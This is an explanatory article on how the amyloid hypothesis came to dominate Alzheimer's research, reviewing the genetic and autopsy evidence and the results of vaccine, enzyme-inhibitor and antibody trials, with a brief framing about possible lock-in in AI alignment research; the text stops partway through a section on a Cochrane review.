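# The amyloid hypothesis in Alzheimer's research: how one theory came to dominate a field, and whether AI alignment could repeat it

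## What is the amyloid hypothesis, and why did it win over the field?

Alzheimer's disease is the most common form of dementia. It usually begins with memory lapses and over some years impairs speech, orientation and finally movement. Two kinds of protein deposit mark the brains of people who have it. Plaques lie between the brain cells and consist mainly of amyloid-beta (Aβ), a short fragment that enzymes cut from the larger amyloid precursor protein (APP). Tangles lie inside the cells and consist of another protein, tau. The amyloid hypothesis, or amyloid cascade hypothesis, is the theory that build-up of Aβ starts the disease and leads to tangles, cell death and dementia.

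The amyloid hypothesis took shape in the early 1990s. Since the early 2000s, a large share of Alzheimer's drug trials have tested treatments based on it, and for most of that time the results were disappointing. Some researchers think the whole field convinced itself of a single answer. Others think it followed the best evidence it had. The dispute is relevant to younger fields where a few people or institutions may control much of the money and prestige, such as AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. But the comparison is of little use without knowing what the hypothesis claimed and why capable people believed it.

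### A rare disease becomes a national cause

In 1907 the German psychiatrist Alois Alzheimer described plaques, tangles and shrinkage in the brain of Auguste Deter, a woman who had died at 55 after developing dementia in middle age. Emil Kraepelin, his superior in Munich, included "Alzheimer's disease" in his 1910 psychiatry textbook and reserved the name for dementia that began before old age. He based the entry on four cases, according to *Alzheimer Syndrome or Age-Related Dementia* (Bermejo-Pareja and del Ser, 2025). For decades it remained a rare diagnosis that mainly specialists recognised. Doctors called confusion in old people "senility", blamed it on hardening of the arteries and accepted it as part of ageing.

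That changed in the 1970s. Pathologists who examined the brains of senile old people often, though not always, found the same plaques and tangles. In a 1976 editorial, the American neurologist Robert Katzman proposed that the rare disease of middle age and the common dementia of old age were one disease, and a "major killer". In 1978 a conference of dementia experts endorsed treating the two as one. Behl (2024), in *In 2024, the amyloid-cascade-hypothesis still remains a working hypothesis*, dates the narrowing of the field to Katzman's editorial, well before anyone had proposed an amyloid cascade.

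The merger suited the new US National Institute on Aging, whose founding director, Robert Butler, needed a reason for Congress to fund research on old age. Zaven Khachaturian, one of his first employees, told APM Reports (2019) that scientists had treated ageing research as "a bit of a joke". Butler had concluded that the public mobilises around specific diseases, not the biology of ageing, so he told Congress that Alzheimer's was "the polio of geriatrics" and helped create the charity that became the Alzheimer's Association. Khachaturian said that the headline was Alzheimer's, and "we defined it very broadly". The strategy worked, and the institute's spending on the disease rose from $0.8 million in 1976 to $80 million in 1989, according to Bermejo-Pareja and del Ser.

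None of this makes the merger wrong, and the lesions did look alike, even under the electron microscope. But the merger mattered later, because the best evidence for amyloid came from families with an inherited form of the disease that starts in middle age, and they account for about 1% of patients. Applying conclusions from those families to the other 99% assumes that both groups have the same disease.

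### The proposed cascade, step by step

APP spans the cell's outer membrane. An enzyme called beta-secretase, or BACE1, cuts it just outside the membrane. A second enzyme, gamma-secretase, then cuts the remaining stump within the membrane, releasing Aβ. When a different enzyme, alpha-secretase, makes the first cut, no Aβ forms.

*The amyloid hypothesis of Alzheimer's disease at 25 years* (Selkoe and Hardy, 2016) explains that gamma-secretase first cuts near the inner face of the membrane, then trims the fragment by three or four amino acids at a time. Thorough trimming leaves mostly Aβ40, which is forty amino acids long and may hinder clumping. Trimming that stops early leaves more Aβ42 and Aβ43, whose extra length makes them repel water and stick to one another. The ratio of long to short fragments therefore matters as well as the total amount.

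The brain makes and clears Aβ throughout life. According to the hypothesis, the disease process starts when production exceeds clearance, either because a mutation raises the output of the long forms or because clearance declines with age. The surplus fragments join into small soluble clumps, called oligomers, and then into fibres that settle as plaques. The brain's immune cells gather around the plaques, and the oligomers weaken the synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells signal. In the 1990s researchers focused mostly on plaques, but over time many came to blame oligomers instead. A 2006 paper on one oligomer, Aβ*56, later became the subject of an image-manipulation scandal.

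The next step in the cascade involves tau, which in a healthy cell binds to microtubules, the cell's internal scaffolding. In Alzheimer's, tau takes on too many phosphate groups, detaches and collects into tangles. The original theory was weakest in explaining how Aβ outside the cell causes this change inside it. *Alzheimer's disease* (Hardy and Higgins, 1992), the article that gave the cascade its name, suggested that APP raises the level of calcium in the cell and that calcium sets off the change in tau, but conceded that the intervening steps were unknown. Later experiments filled part of the gap. Oligomers from patients' brains altered tau in cultured rat nerve cells and damaged the cells' branches, but did no such damage when the experimenters had first suppressed tau.

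Finally, synapses disappear, cells die and the person develops dementia. The sequence is slow. Selkoe and Hardy report that in families with inherited Alzheimer's, Aβ42 in the spinal fluid begins to fall as early as 25 years before symptoms are expected, plaques appear on scans about 15 years before, and subtle memory problems begin about 10 years before.

### A strong claim and a weak one

The term "amyloid hypothesis" covers two claims. The strong claim is that amyloid drives the disease throughout, so the damage at every stage depends on the Aβ still present. The weak claim is that amyloid starts the disease, but tau, inflammation or something else may then keep it going without amyloid.

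The early papers tended to state the hypothesis strongly. Hardy and Higgins called the deposits "the causative agent of Alzheimer's pathology" and everything else "the direct result" (quoted in *The Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis 2.0 for Alzheimer's Disease and Aging-Associated Cognitive Decline*). A year earlier, in *Amyloid deposition as the central event in the aetiology of Alzheimer's disease*, Hardy and Allsop had thought the same sequence "likely to occur in all cases". In a 2002 review, Hardy and Selkoe still described amyloid as the "primary influence driving" the disease. By 2016, Selkoe and Hardy preferred "a very early, often initiating factor". The word "often" weakens the claim considerably, since it allows for cases that begin in some other way.

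The two claims make different predictions about drugs. If amyloid drives the disease throughout, removing it should help patients at any stage, at least somewhat. If amyloid only starts the disease, removing it may do nothing for people who already have symptoms. Supporters of the weak claim compare amyloid to a match that has started a forest fire, where blowing out the match no longer helps. They may well be right, but this makes the weak claim much harder to test. A failed trial in patients with symptoms counts only against the strong claim, and a fair trial of the weak claim would have to treat healthy people and follow them for years.

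### The evidence that persuaded people

In *Alzheimer's disease* (1984), George Glenner and Caine Wong of the University of California, San Diego, reported that they had purified the protein that clogs blood vessels in the brains of Alzheimer's patients. Its sequence matched none then on record. A few months later, in *Alzheimer's disease and Down's syndrome* (1984), they reported isolating the same protein from the brain of an adult with Down syndrome. People with Down syndrome have a third copy of chromosome 21, so Glenner and Wong guessed that the genetic fault in Alzheimer's was on that chromosome too. In 1987 four laboratories independently identified the parent protein, APP, and its gene did turn out to be on chromosome 21.

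Down syndrome later provided some of the better evidence for the theory. People with Down syndrome usually have three copies of the APP gene, and almost all of those who do develop the brain changes of Alzheimer's. Those who die in their early or middle teens already have diffuse plaques, but tangles appear only later. Geneticists have since found rare people who have the syndrome without the extra gene, or the extra gene without the syndrome. The first group does not get Alzheimer's, while the second does, typically in their mid-fifties. This is strong evidence that too much APP over a lifetime is enough to cause the disease.

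The finding that excited researchers came from a family in Nottingham. Carol Jennings, a schoolteacher whose father and several aunts and uncles had all developed Alzheimer's in their fifties, answered an advertisement that the geneticist John Hardy had placed in a charity newsletter. According to Quanta Magazine's *What Causes Alzheimer's?*, Hardy's colleague Marie-Christine Chartier-Harlin found in November 1990 that affected members of the family carried a mutation in the APP gene, and the group published the finding in *Nature* in February 1991. The mutation changed the protein that gives rise to Aβ, and it was inherited along with the disease.

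Hardy and Gerald Higgins wrote their 1992 article over a long weekend. Hardy recalls arguing that if amyloid causes the disease in one family with inherited Alzheimer's, "maybe amyloid is the cause in all cases". This extended the idea from the 1% of cases that are inherited to the other 99%, and in 1992 there was little direct evidence for doing so beyond the similar lesions in both groups. *Science* printed the article without changes, and other papers have cited it more than 10,000 times.

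In 1995 researchers found that mutations in two more genes, presenilin 1 and presenilin 2, also cause Alzheimer's in middle age. Presenilin 1 turned out to be the gene most often responsible. Nobody knew at first what presenilins did, but later work showed that they form the active site of gamma-secretase, the enzyme that makes the second cut. So every known dominant mutation for early Alzheimer's affects either the protein that enzymes cut into Aβ or the enzyme that does the cutting. Selkoe and Hardy fairly call this the linchpin of the case, because geneticists searching for causes without regard to any theory had found three genes involved in the same reaction.

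One group disputed even the presenilin evidence. It argued that the mutations do harm by stopping presenilin from doing its normal work, that Aβ is a side effect, and that some of the mutations lower Aβ and barely raise the share of Aβ42. Selkoe and Hardy answer that those experiments may have missed a rise in Aβ43, that carriers show no sign of losing presenilin's other functions, and that over 99% of patients have normal presenilin. The last reply is also awkward for the amyloid hypothesis, because those patients lack the presenilin mutations on which much of its case depends.

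Another gene, APOE, linked amyloid to ordinary, late-onset Alzheimer's. In 1993 researchers found that a common variant, APOE4, raises the risk of the disease. In mice carrying the human versions of the gene, APOE4 slows the clearance of Aβ. Nelson, Alafuzoff and colleagues (2012), in *Correlation of Alzheimer Disease Neuropathologic Changes With Cognitive Status*, observed that all the genetic factors that strongly affect risk, including APOE4, are associated with more Aβ deposits in at least one experimental system. But the APOE protein also carries cholesterol and has many other functions, and Behl complains that for years scientists studied it mainly for its effect on amyloid. Later surveys of the whole genome found dozens of weaker risk genes, many of them involved in the immune system and the handling of fats. Selkoe and Hardy connect several of these genes to the clearance of Aβ, while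 Behl takes them as proof that the disease has many causes.

In 1995, Dora Games and colleagues gave drug makers the animal they needed, a mouse that made large amounts of mutant human APP and developed plaques. Companies could now give a compound to a mouse and see whether the plaques shrank. But the mice had no tangles, lost few if any nerve cells, and made far more APP than any natural mouse. They were a good test of whether a drug could remove amyloid, but because they didn't develop the later stages of the disease, they could show little about whether removing it would help a person with dementia. Mice with an added mutant human tau gene developed both plaques and tangles in 2001, and human nerve cells grown in a gel did the same in 2014, but both models had artificially high levels of the mutant proteins.

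The last major genetic finding came in 2012, two decades after the theory. The Icelandic company deCODE Genetics searched the whole genomes of 1,795 Icelanders for rare variants in the APP gene and found one, A673T, that protects against Alzheimer's. The company's statement, *Study Indicates Link Between Age-Related Cognitive Decline and Alzheimer’s Disease* (2012), adds that carriers aged 80 to 100 also did better on cognitive tests than other people their age, even excluding known Alzheimer's cases. *Identification of rare variants in Alzheimer’s disease* reports that the odds of carrying the variant were about 5.3 times as high in healthy old people as in patients. The variant changes APP right beside the spot where beta-secretase cuts it, and in cells it reduced the cutting of APP and the formation of amyloid by 40 to 50%. Kári Stefánsson, deCODE's chief executive, said in Bio-IT World's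 *Kari Stefansson on deCODE’s Alzheimer’s Discovery, Future Plans* (2012) that drug companies now had their proof of concept for blocking beta-secretase.

The theory had lacked this kind of evidence, which concerned the common disease of old age and linked lower Aβ to less dementia, the reverse of the harmful mutations' effect. The evidence has limits, though. The variant is so rare outside the Nordic countries that searches in more than 4,300 white Americans and 11,000 Asians found no carriers. It lowers Aβ from birth, whereas a drug started at 75 can lower it only late in life. *Processing of Mutant β-Amyloid Precursor Protein and the Clinicopathological Features* collects cell studies showing that the variant also reduces the other product of the beta-secretase cut, the stump left in the membrane. The genetics therefore implicates APP processing very strongly and Aβ itself somewhat less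 strongly. Beta-secretase drugs later failed in trials.

### What did not fit

Much of the contrary evidence was older than the theory. In 1933 the pathologist Nils Gellerstedt reported that 84% of people over 65 had tangles, whether or not they had dementia, and concluded that both plaques and tangles were nonspecific signs of aging. Starting in the late 1940s, a group of English researchers counted lesions more carefully and set thresholds meant to separate people with dementia from those without it. According to Bermejo-Pareja and del Ser, close to half of the mentally normal old people exceeded the thresholds for plaques.

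By 1988, autopsies had made the link between plaques and dementia harder to explain. Of 137 nursing-home residents autopsied in one study, ten had many plaques in the cortex even though they had been among the best performers in the home. In another series from the same period, six of nine very old people without dementia had many plaques, while every subject with many tangles in the cortex had had dementia.

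Scans of living people later confirmed that plaques are common in healthy people. *Prevalence of Cerebral Amyloid Pathology in Persons Without Dementia* (Jansen and Ossenkoppele, 2015) pooled many studies and found signs of amyloid in 10% of people with normal cognition at age 50 and 44% at age 90.

The second difficulty was that patients with more plaques were not reliably worse off, as they should be if plaques do the damage. *Neuropathological Indexes of Alzheimer's Disease in Demented and Nondemented Persons*, an autopsy study of 37 patients and five healthy controls, found that plaques separated the two groups well but were dense in patients at every level of severity. Tangles tracked severity better. Nelson and 36 colleagues, many of them leading neuropathologists, reviewed the whole literature and also concluded that cognitive impairment correlates best with the burden of tangles in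 the cortex, and that plaques alone are not enough to produce severe dementia.

The order in which plaques and tangles appear was also a problem, because small numbers of tangles appear near the base of the brain and around its memory centres in people who have no plaques, including young people. Reitz (2012), in *Alzheimer's Disease and the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis*, adds that plaques and tangles seem to be distributed through the cortex independently of each other, and that APP rises after head injuries, as if the brain produced it in response to damage. On that reading, amyloid is a result of damage rather than its cause. Hardy and Higgins had mentioned the link with injury in 1992 and included it in the cascade as another possible trigger of amyloid deposits.

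Some of the defenders' answers were good. The disease takes two or three decades to develop, so many people will have plaques but no symptoms yet. *Tangles and plaques in nondemented aging and 'preclinical' Alzheimer's disease* (1999), an autopsy study, partly supports this. It found that people without dementia but with widespread plaques also had more tangles than their peers, and that the number rose faster with age, as it would if they were developing the disease. Mutations also settle part of the question of whether plaques or tangles come first. Tau mutations cause a different dementia, with tangles but no plaques, whereas APP mutations lead to both. So amyloid can bring on tangles in humans, and nobody has clearly shown the reverse.

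Other answers were harder to check at the time. Selkoe and Hardy suggest that plaques may be fairly harmless stores that soak up toxic oligomers until they are full. They cite a comparison of brains with similar numbers of plaques, in which the ratio of oligomers to plaques was much lower in people without dementia, with no overlap between the two groups. This explanation moved the blame from plaques, which doctors could see on a scan, to oligomers, which they could not. Amyloid also leads to dementia less reliably than the cascade might suggest. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Blood-Based Biomarker Panels*, fewer than half of the unimpaired people in their seventies who had both amyloid and abnormal tau developed dementia within 14 years.

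The early evidence supported the weak claim well for the inherited form of the disease and adequately for the common form. It supported the strong claim poorly, because a driver of the disease should correlate with its severity, and plaques did not.

### Why the theory won

Few of the competing ideas had been refuted. Some researchers blamed tau for the disease, others inflammation, cholesterol or the cell's energy supply, and Ruth Itzhaki blamed a virus. Ralph Nixon, then at Harvard, had seen enzymes from lysosomes, the cell's waste-disposal units, leaking into plaques. He suspected that nerve cells fail from within before plaques form. *Morphological and Molecular Profiling of Amyloid-β Species in Alzheimer’s Pathogenesis* lists eleven rival hypotheses proposed over the years.

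The amyloid hypothesis was more clearly defined than its rivals. It offered a molecule, a gene and, before long, a mouse model, which gave drug companies something specific to work on. The alternatives mostly described cells failing in many ways at once. A 2014 critique, *Inconsistencies and Controversies Surrounding the Amyloid Hypothesis of Alzheimer's Disease*, concedes that the hypothesis gave focus to a field with dozens of unrelated theories, and adds that its simplicity made it easy to explain to funding bodies, companies and the public. Khachaturian remembered being elated that he could now tell Congress, "We discovered the gene. We discovered the molecule". Hardy says amyloid won a "Darwinian competition" among ideas. But according to Quanta Magazine, the rival ideas were vague partly because so few people had received money to develop them.

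By the end of the 1990s, amyloid had won the contest for funding. Nixon thought the field was "monolithic in its thinking" well before then. Still, the mutations in APP and the presenilins, Down syndrome and the new mouse models gave a funder in 1996 sound reasons to put a large share of the money into amyloid. Decades of autopsies were also a reason to reserve a substantial sum for tau and other hypotheses.

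### How to tell whether a field is locked in

Lock-in occurs when a field keeps its resources on one approach more firmly than the evidence warrants because institutions make switching difficult. Claims of lock-in are easy to make in hindsight, so they need a test that could show they are wrong.

Between 2002 and 2012, amyloid accounted for 48% of the Alzheimer's drugs in development and 65.6% of the clinical trials, according to Quanta Magazine. This concentration could mean that the field was locked in to one theory, or that it had found the right target and was pursuing it hard, so it doesn't prove lock-in by itself. Randall Bateman, who runs trials in families with inherited Alzheimer's, takes the second view. He told APM Reports that the vast majority of the evidence supported amyloid at the time and still did.

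A better test is to date the findings that should have raised or lowered confidence in the theory, then check whether its share of grants, trials and posts rose and fell with them. Some lag is to be expected because trials take years. The drug company Eli Lilly, for example, began a second large trial of its anti-amyloid antibody solanezumab in 2013 and didn't get the result until 2016. The trials running in any year therefore reflect what people believed several years earlier. Large trials also cost far more than laboratory work, so spending overstates the support for whichever theory has reached the clinic. But lag doesn't explain a share that stays the same through a decade of bad results.

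Even that would not be enough to show lock-in, because the cause has to lie in institutions. Researchers may stay with a theory after bad results because they still judge it the best available, and they may be right. Lock-in requires something that would keep them working on the theory even if they had changed their minds, such as reviewers who mark down other proposals, or careers and company budgets that depend on it. Khachaturian, a former head of Alzheimer's research at the National Institute on Aging, has described something similar. He says supporters of amyloid came to form the majority on the committees that judged grant applications and journal papers. He was well placed to know, but this is one man's recollection, and records of what reviewers funded and rejected would be better evidence.

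By this test, the charge has little support for the years from 1984 to the late 1990s, because funding for the amyloid hypothesis and evidence for it were growing together. The two could diverge only after companies had given anti-amyloid drugs to large numbers of patients and results began to come in.

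## What have trials of amyloid drugs shown?

The first trial of a treatment meant to remove amyloid from patients' brains began in 2000. Since then companies have tested such drugs on tens of thousands of people, mostly in trials of the same design. Researchers assign patients at random to the drug or a placebo, don't tell patients or doctors who is getting which, and compare how far each group declines over a year or two. Because Alzheimer's patients nearly always get worse, a drug succeeds if it slows their decline.

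Most of the results below use two scales, on which higher scores are worse. The ADAS-Cog is a set of memory, language and reasoning tasks. The CDR-SB rates dementia severity from 0 to 18. A clinician interviews the patient and someone close to them, then scores six areas, such as memory and personal care, from 0 to 3 each. To measure plaques in living people, researchers inject a radioactive tracer that sticks to amyloid and take a PET scan.

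### The vaccine

AN1792, a vaccine made by Elan Pharmaceuticals, combined Aβ42 with an ingredient to provoke the immune system, so that patients would make their own antibodies against amyloid. It had prevented plaques in young mice and reduced them in old mice. After a safety trial in 80 patients, a larger trial gave the vaccine to 300 people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's and saline to 72. *Clinical effects of Abeta immunization (AN1792) in patients with AD* (2005) reports that 18 of the 300 developed meningoencephalitis, an inflammation of the brain and its membranes. The investigators stopped the injections when most patients had received two of the planned six. According to *Targeting Beta Amyloid*, 12 of the 18 recovered and six still had symptoms when the trial ended.

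Only 59 vaccinated patients made enough antibodies to count as responders. They did no better than the placebo group on the ADAS-Cog or four other standard measures, but somewhat better on a composite of neuropsychological tests. This is weak evidence of benefit, because the responders may have been healthier to begin with than the placebo group as a whole, and one favourable result among several can easily occur by chance.

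The smaller safety trial was more informative because some participants agreed to donate their brains. Nicoll, Buckland and colleagues (2019), in *Persistent neuropathological effects 14 years following amyloid-β immunization in Alzheimer's disease*, examined the brains of 22 who had died up to 15 years later. Five had never had Alzheimer's, which shows how often doctors misdiagnosed it before they could scan for amyloid. Of the 16 vaccinated patients who did have it, 14 showed signs of plaque removal, and in five the plaques had almost gone. All five had still progressed to severe dementia. Patches of cortex without plaques contained less tau than patches with them, but tangles had spread widely.

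This is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that amyloid drives the disease throughout, but it fits the weak claim that amyloid only starts it. However, five brains is a small sample, and nobody knows how soon after the injections the plaques disappeared or what happened to the oligomers. Two later vaccines, CAD106 and ACC-001, were safer in small trials but had no effect on cognition either.

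### Drugs that block the enzymes

Two enzymes cut Aβ out of its parent protein, so a drug that blocks either one should reduce how much Aβ the brain makes. Eli Lilly's semagacestat blocks gamma-secretase, which makes the second cut. Doody, Raman and colleagues tested two doses against placebo in 1,537 patients (*A phase 3 trial of semagacestat for treatment of Alzheimer's disease*, 2013). Lilly stopped the trial early. Patients on the higher dose had declined more than the placebo group on the CDR-SB and in their daily activities, and patients on the drug had more skin cancers and infections.

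Semagacestat harmed patients, but its trial provides little evidence about the amyloid hypothesis. *A Critique of the Drug Discovery and Phase 3 Clinical Programs* notes that the drug changed neither Aβ in the spinal fluid nor plaques on scans. *Peripheral and central effects of γ-secretase inhibition by semagacestat in Alzheimer’s disease* acknowledges that the data do not confirm that the drug blocked gamma-secretase sufficiently in the brain, though few patients had their spinal fluid tested, possibly at the wrong time. Gamma-secretase also cuts many other proteins, and interfering with this may explain the harm. Tarenflurbil, another drug aimed at gamma-secretase, had no effect in 1,649 people with mild Alzheimer's.

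Merck's verubecestat was a better test because it clearly had its intended biochemical effect. It blocks beta-secretase, the enzyme that makes the first cut, and lowers Aβ in the spinal fluid by 60 to 75%. The first large trial, which *New treatments in Alzheimer’s disease* summarises, enrolled 1,958 people with mild to moderate disease. Merck ended it five months early because the drug had no prospect of showing a benefit. *Further analyses of the safety of verubecestat* found more falls, weight loss, disturbed sleep and suicidal thoughts among those who took it.

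Perhaps these patients had started treatment too late. Merck had already begun a second trial, in people with memory problems and amyloid in the brain but no dementia yet. *Randomized Trial of Verubecestat for Prodromal Alzheimer's Disease* (Egan, Kost and colleagues, 2019) reports that over two years the placebo group worsened by 1.58 points on the CDR-SB and the high-dose group by 2.02. People on the high dose also developed dementia at a higher rate, 25.5 cases per 100 patient-years against 19.3 on placebo. Merck stopped this trial early as well. The Hospitalist's *Failed trials suggest amyloid is not a practical therapeutic target* describes similarly negative results for Janssen's beta-secretase drug, atabecestat, in a trial of 557 people without symptoms who were at risk of dementia.

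These results weakened the idea that the protective Icelandic variant was a proof of concept for these drugs. Verubecestat lowered Aβ by more than the variant does in cells, and patients got worse. The comparison isn't exact, because the variant changes only APP and acts from birth, while the drug also stops beta-secretase from cutting other proteins. Egan and colleagues suspect that the enzyme helps healthy synapses work. The trials show that blocking beta-secretase this strongly in people with symptoms is harmful, but they cannot separate the effect of lower Aβ from the other effects of blocking the enzyme.

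### The first antibodies

Anti-amyloid antibodies avoid that difficulty because they don't act on the enzymes. They bind Aβ that the brain has already made, which helps the body clear it or stops it from clumping. Their characteristic side effect is amyloid-related imaging abnormalities (ARIA), which are swelling or small bleeds that show up on brain scans. Most people with ARIA notice nothing, but some have headaches, confusion or seizures, and a few have died.

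Bapineuzumab, the first antibody to reach large trials, binds both loose and clumped Aβ. The first two trials included about 2,200 people with mild to moderate disease. The sponsors dropped the highest dose early because too many patients on it had brain swelling with symptoms. *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer’s Disease and the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis*, a review of the whole class, reports no benefit on either main outcome. Among carriers of the risk gene APOE4, plaques barely changed in those treated but increased in those on placebo. *Bapineuzumab for mild to moderate Alzheimer’s disease* reports that the drug had no effect on cognition, daily function or plaques in two further trials.

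Lilly's solanezumab binds only single, soluble Aβ fragments, so it causes little ARIA but doesn't clear plaques. Two trials of about 1,000 people each failed. When Lilly reanalyzed the data, the drug seemed to have slowed decline in patients with mild disease, so in 2013 the company began the trial whose result arrived in 2016. It enrolled 2,129 people, all with mild dementia and confirmed amyloid. *Methodological Issues in Randomized Clinical Trials for Prodromal Alzheimer's and Parkinson's Disease* lists the outcome as "No efficacy".

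A later analysis pooled all 3,437 patients with mild disease from the three trials and found that solanezumab, which almost everyone calls a failure, slowed decline by 14 to 21%, depending on the scale. This probably overstates the drug's effect, since the pool includes the patients in whom Lilly first noticed it. Even so, the figure is not far below the 27% slowing that later brought another antibody into clinical use.

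Two other antibodies from Roche also failed. *Disease Modifying Monoclonal Antibodies and Symptomatic Pharmacological Treatment for Alzheimer’s Disease* describes twin trials of crenezumab, which binds preferentially to oligomers, in 813 people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia. Roche ended both trials after an early look at the data. ARIA was rare, and the drug had no measurable benefit.

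Roche tested gantenerumab first at low doses and then at a much higher one. The first trial, in 799 people, compared two low doses with placebo and stopped in 2014 with no benefit. In a small group who had scans, the larger dose had reduced plaques by only 4.8%. Roche concluded that the doses had been too low and ran two trials of the higher dose, with 1,965 people in total. By the second year, plaques had fallen by about 45%. Over 27 months, the treated groups declined 0.31 and 0.19 points less than the placebo groups on the CDR-SB, differences small enough to be due to chance. About a quarter of the people given the drug had brain swelling on scans.

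### Aducanumab and the surrogate endpoint

Biogen tested aducanumab, an antibody that clears plaques, in two identically designed trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE. Together they enrolled about 3,300 people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia. In March 2019 Biogen and its partner Eisai stopped both trials for futility, meaning that the trials were unlikely to succeed if continued, according to an interim calculation. The calculation used data up to December 2018 and assumed that the drug worked equally well in both trials.

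Patients had continued treatment in the meantime, and seven months later Biogen announced different results from the larger set of data. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose had declined 0.39 points less on the CDR-SB than the placebo group, a slowing of 22%. In ENGAGE, patients on the same dose had done very slightly worse than the placebo group. Biogen attributed the difference to a rule change midway through the trials that let more people take the full dose for longer, which it said had benefited EMERGE more because EMERGE enrolled later. That may be right, but Biogen proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and only another trial could have tested it.

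In November 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked a panel of outside advisers whether EMERGE could serve as the main evidence that aducanumab worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and none said yes. In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway, on grounds it had not put to the panel, and three of the advisers resigned. The FDA used accelerated approval, which lets it rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. It judged that the surrogate, removal of plaques, was "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and gave Biogen until 2030 to confirm the benefit with another trial.

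Drugs that lower blood pressure generally prevent strokes, so a company can use blood pressure as a surrogate instead of waiting to count strokes. But a measurement can track a disease without reliably showing whether a treatment helps. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which predict sudden death, until a trial found that the drugs increased deaths. To justify plaque removal as a surrogate, the FDA needed evidence that patients do better when a drug removes plaques. Aducanumab itself reduced plaques considerably in both trials but slowed decline in only one.

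Few patients took aducanumab. About 35% of people on the high dose had shown brain swelling on scans, and the initial price was $56,000 a year. European regulators refused to approve the drug, and Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, decided to pay for it only within clinical trials. In 2024 Biogen dropped the drug and ended the trial meant to confirm its benefit, so the FDA never learned whether its surrogate had correctly predicted a benefit to patients.

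### Lecanemab and donanemab

Eisai and Biogen's next antibody, lecanemab, binds soluble clumps of Aβ and also reduces plaques. *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease*, by van Dyck, Swanson and colleagues, reports the main trial, in which 1,795 people with early disease received infusions of the drug or placebo every two weeks for 18 months. Lecanemab slowed decline on the CDR-SB, which was the trial's main goal. It also greatly reduced amyloid, by 59 centiloids more than placebo according to McKnight's Senior Living. On the centiloid scale, 0 is the average for healthy young people and 100 is the average for people with typical Alzheimer's dementia. Scans showed swelling in 12.6% of the lecanemab group and 1.7% of the placebo group. The FDA first approved the drug in January 2023, based on plaque removal, and gave it full approval six months later, based on the clinical result.

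Lilly's donanemab binds a form of Aβ found only in plaques, and patients can stop taking it once the plaques have gone. *Donanemab in Early Symptomatic Alzheimer Disease* (Sims, Zimmer and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in 1,736 people, who were also scanned for tau. After 18 months, the donanemab group had declined about 0.7 points less on the CDR-SB than the placebo group. The drug slowed decline by a larger percentage in people with less tau, which suggests that it works better earlier in the disease. Scans showed brain swelling in 24% of the donanemab group, about a quarter of whom had symptoms. The investigators linked three deaths to donanemab and one to placebo.

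The table shows these results alongside those of the other drugs whose trials reported a CDR-SB difference. It gives the result for the higher dose where a trial tested two.

| Drug | People in the trials | Length | CDR-SB compared with placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verubecestat | 1,454 | 24 months, stopped early | 0.44 points worse |
| Gantenerumab, two later trials | 1,965 | 27 months | 0.31 and 0.19 better, neither significant |
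| Aducanumab, two trials | about 3,300 | 18 months, stopped early | 0.39 better and 0.03 worse |
| Lecanemab | 1,795 | 18 months | 0.45 better |
| Donanemab | 1,736 | 18 months | about 0.7 better |

Of the antibodies, donanemab and lecanemab clear plaques fastest and most completely, and they have the best results, though the pattern is rough. It is the strongest evidence from any trial that amyloid contributes to decline in people who already have symptoms. It supports a modest version of the strong claim, that amyloid still causes some of the damage at that stage but evidently not most of it.

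### What would a patient notice?

Lecanemab's result can sound large or small depending on what it is compared with. Both groups began the trial at about 3.2 points on the 18-point CDR-SB scale. Over 18 months, according to The Hospitalist, the placebo group worsened by 1.66 points and the lecanemab group by 1.21, a difference of 0.45 points. This means the drug slowed decline by 27% relative to placebo, which is the figure in most headlines, while the difference is 2.5% of the whole scale.

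Both figures can mislead. The 27% slowing is relative, so it doesn't show how little the average patient declined in 18 months. The absolute difference, 2.5% of the scale, makes the drug's effect look a little too small, because even a drug that stopped the disease completely would have made a difference of only 1.66 points, or 9% of the scale.

Supporters prefer to express the result as time. Medicom reports an estimate that the lecanemab group would take 25.5 months to reach the score the placebo group had at 18 months, a delay of seven and a half months. That estimate projects beyond the end of the placebo comparison, and a more cautious one uses only the 18 months of trial data. If the placebo group declined steadily, it had declined by 1.21 points at about 13 months. The lecanemab group took 18 months to decline by that amount, about five months longer.

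It is unclear whether a family would notice lecanemab's average benefit of 0.45 points on the CDR-SB. Clinicians score the scale in half points and whole points, so 0.45 is slightly less than the smallest change that one person can show. pharmaphorum's *Mixed results for experimental Alzheimer's therapies at CTAD* (2026) reports that clinicians generally regard a one-point difference as highly meaningful, and lecanemab achieved less than half of that. Defenders of the drugs reply that such thresholds describe change in one patient, whereas 0.45 is an average, and that a one-point gap after 18 months would have required the drug to prevent 60% of all decline. Both replies are correct and explain why a useful drug might miss the threshold, but they aren't evidence that lecanemab is useful.

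A minority of patients can also benefit more than the average suggests. AMA's *Promising monoclonal antibody joins fight against Alzheimer’s* reports that about half of the people on the drug in the donanemab trial had not progressed after a year, compared with about a third on placebo. Taken at face value, these figures mean that about one patient in six stayed stable for that year because of the drug. Nobody can identify those patients, because twice as many others would have stayed stable without it.

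The measured benefit may also be biased, because brain swelling and reactions to the infusion can reveal to patients and doctors who is getting the drug. The CDR-SB relies on interviews, and a relative who thinks the patient is getting the drug may describe the same week more favourably. This bias need not explain the whole effect, but even a small bias matters when the effect is 0.45 points.

### The Cochrane review and its critics

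In April 2026 Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, published *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies for people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia*, a review combining 17 trials of seven antibodies with 20,342 participants in total. Drug companies funded all the trials. Because the trials used different versions of the tests, the reviewers expressed the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely patients differ from one another. At 18 months the difference was −0.11 on cognition, in favour of the drugs, and −0.12 on the CDR-SB. With an effect of 0.11, a randomly chosen treated patient would have a better score than a randomly chosen placebo patient about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the drug had no effect.

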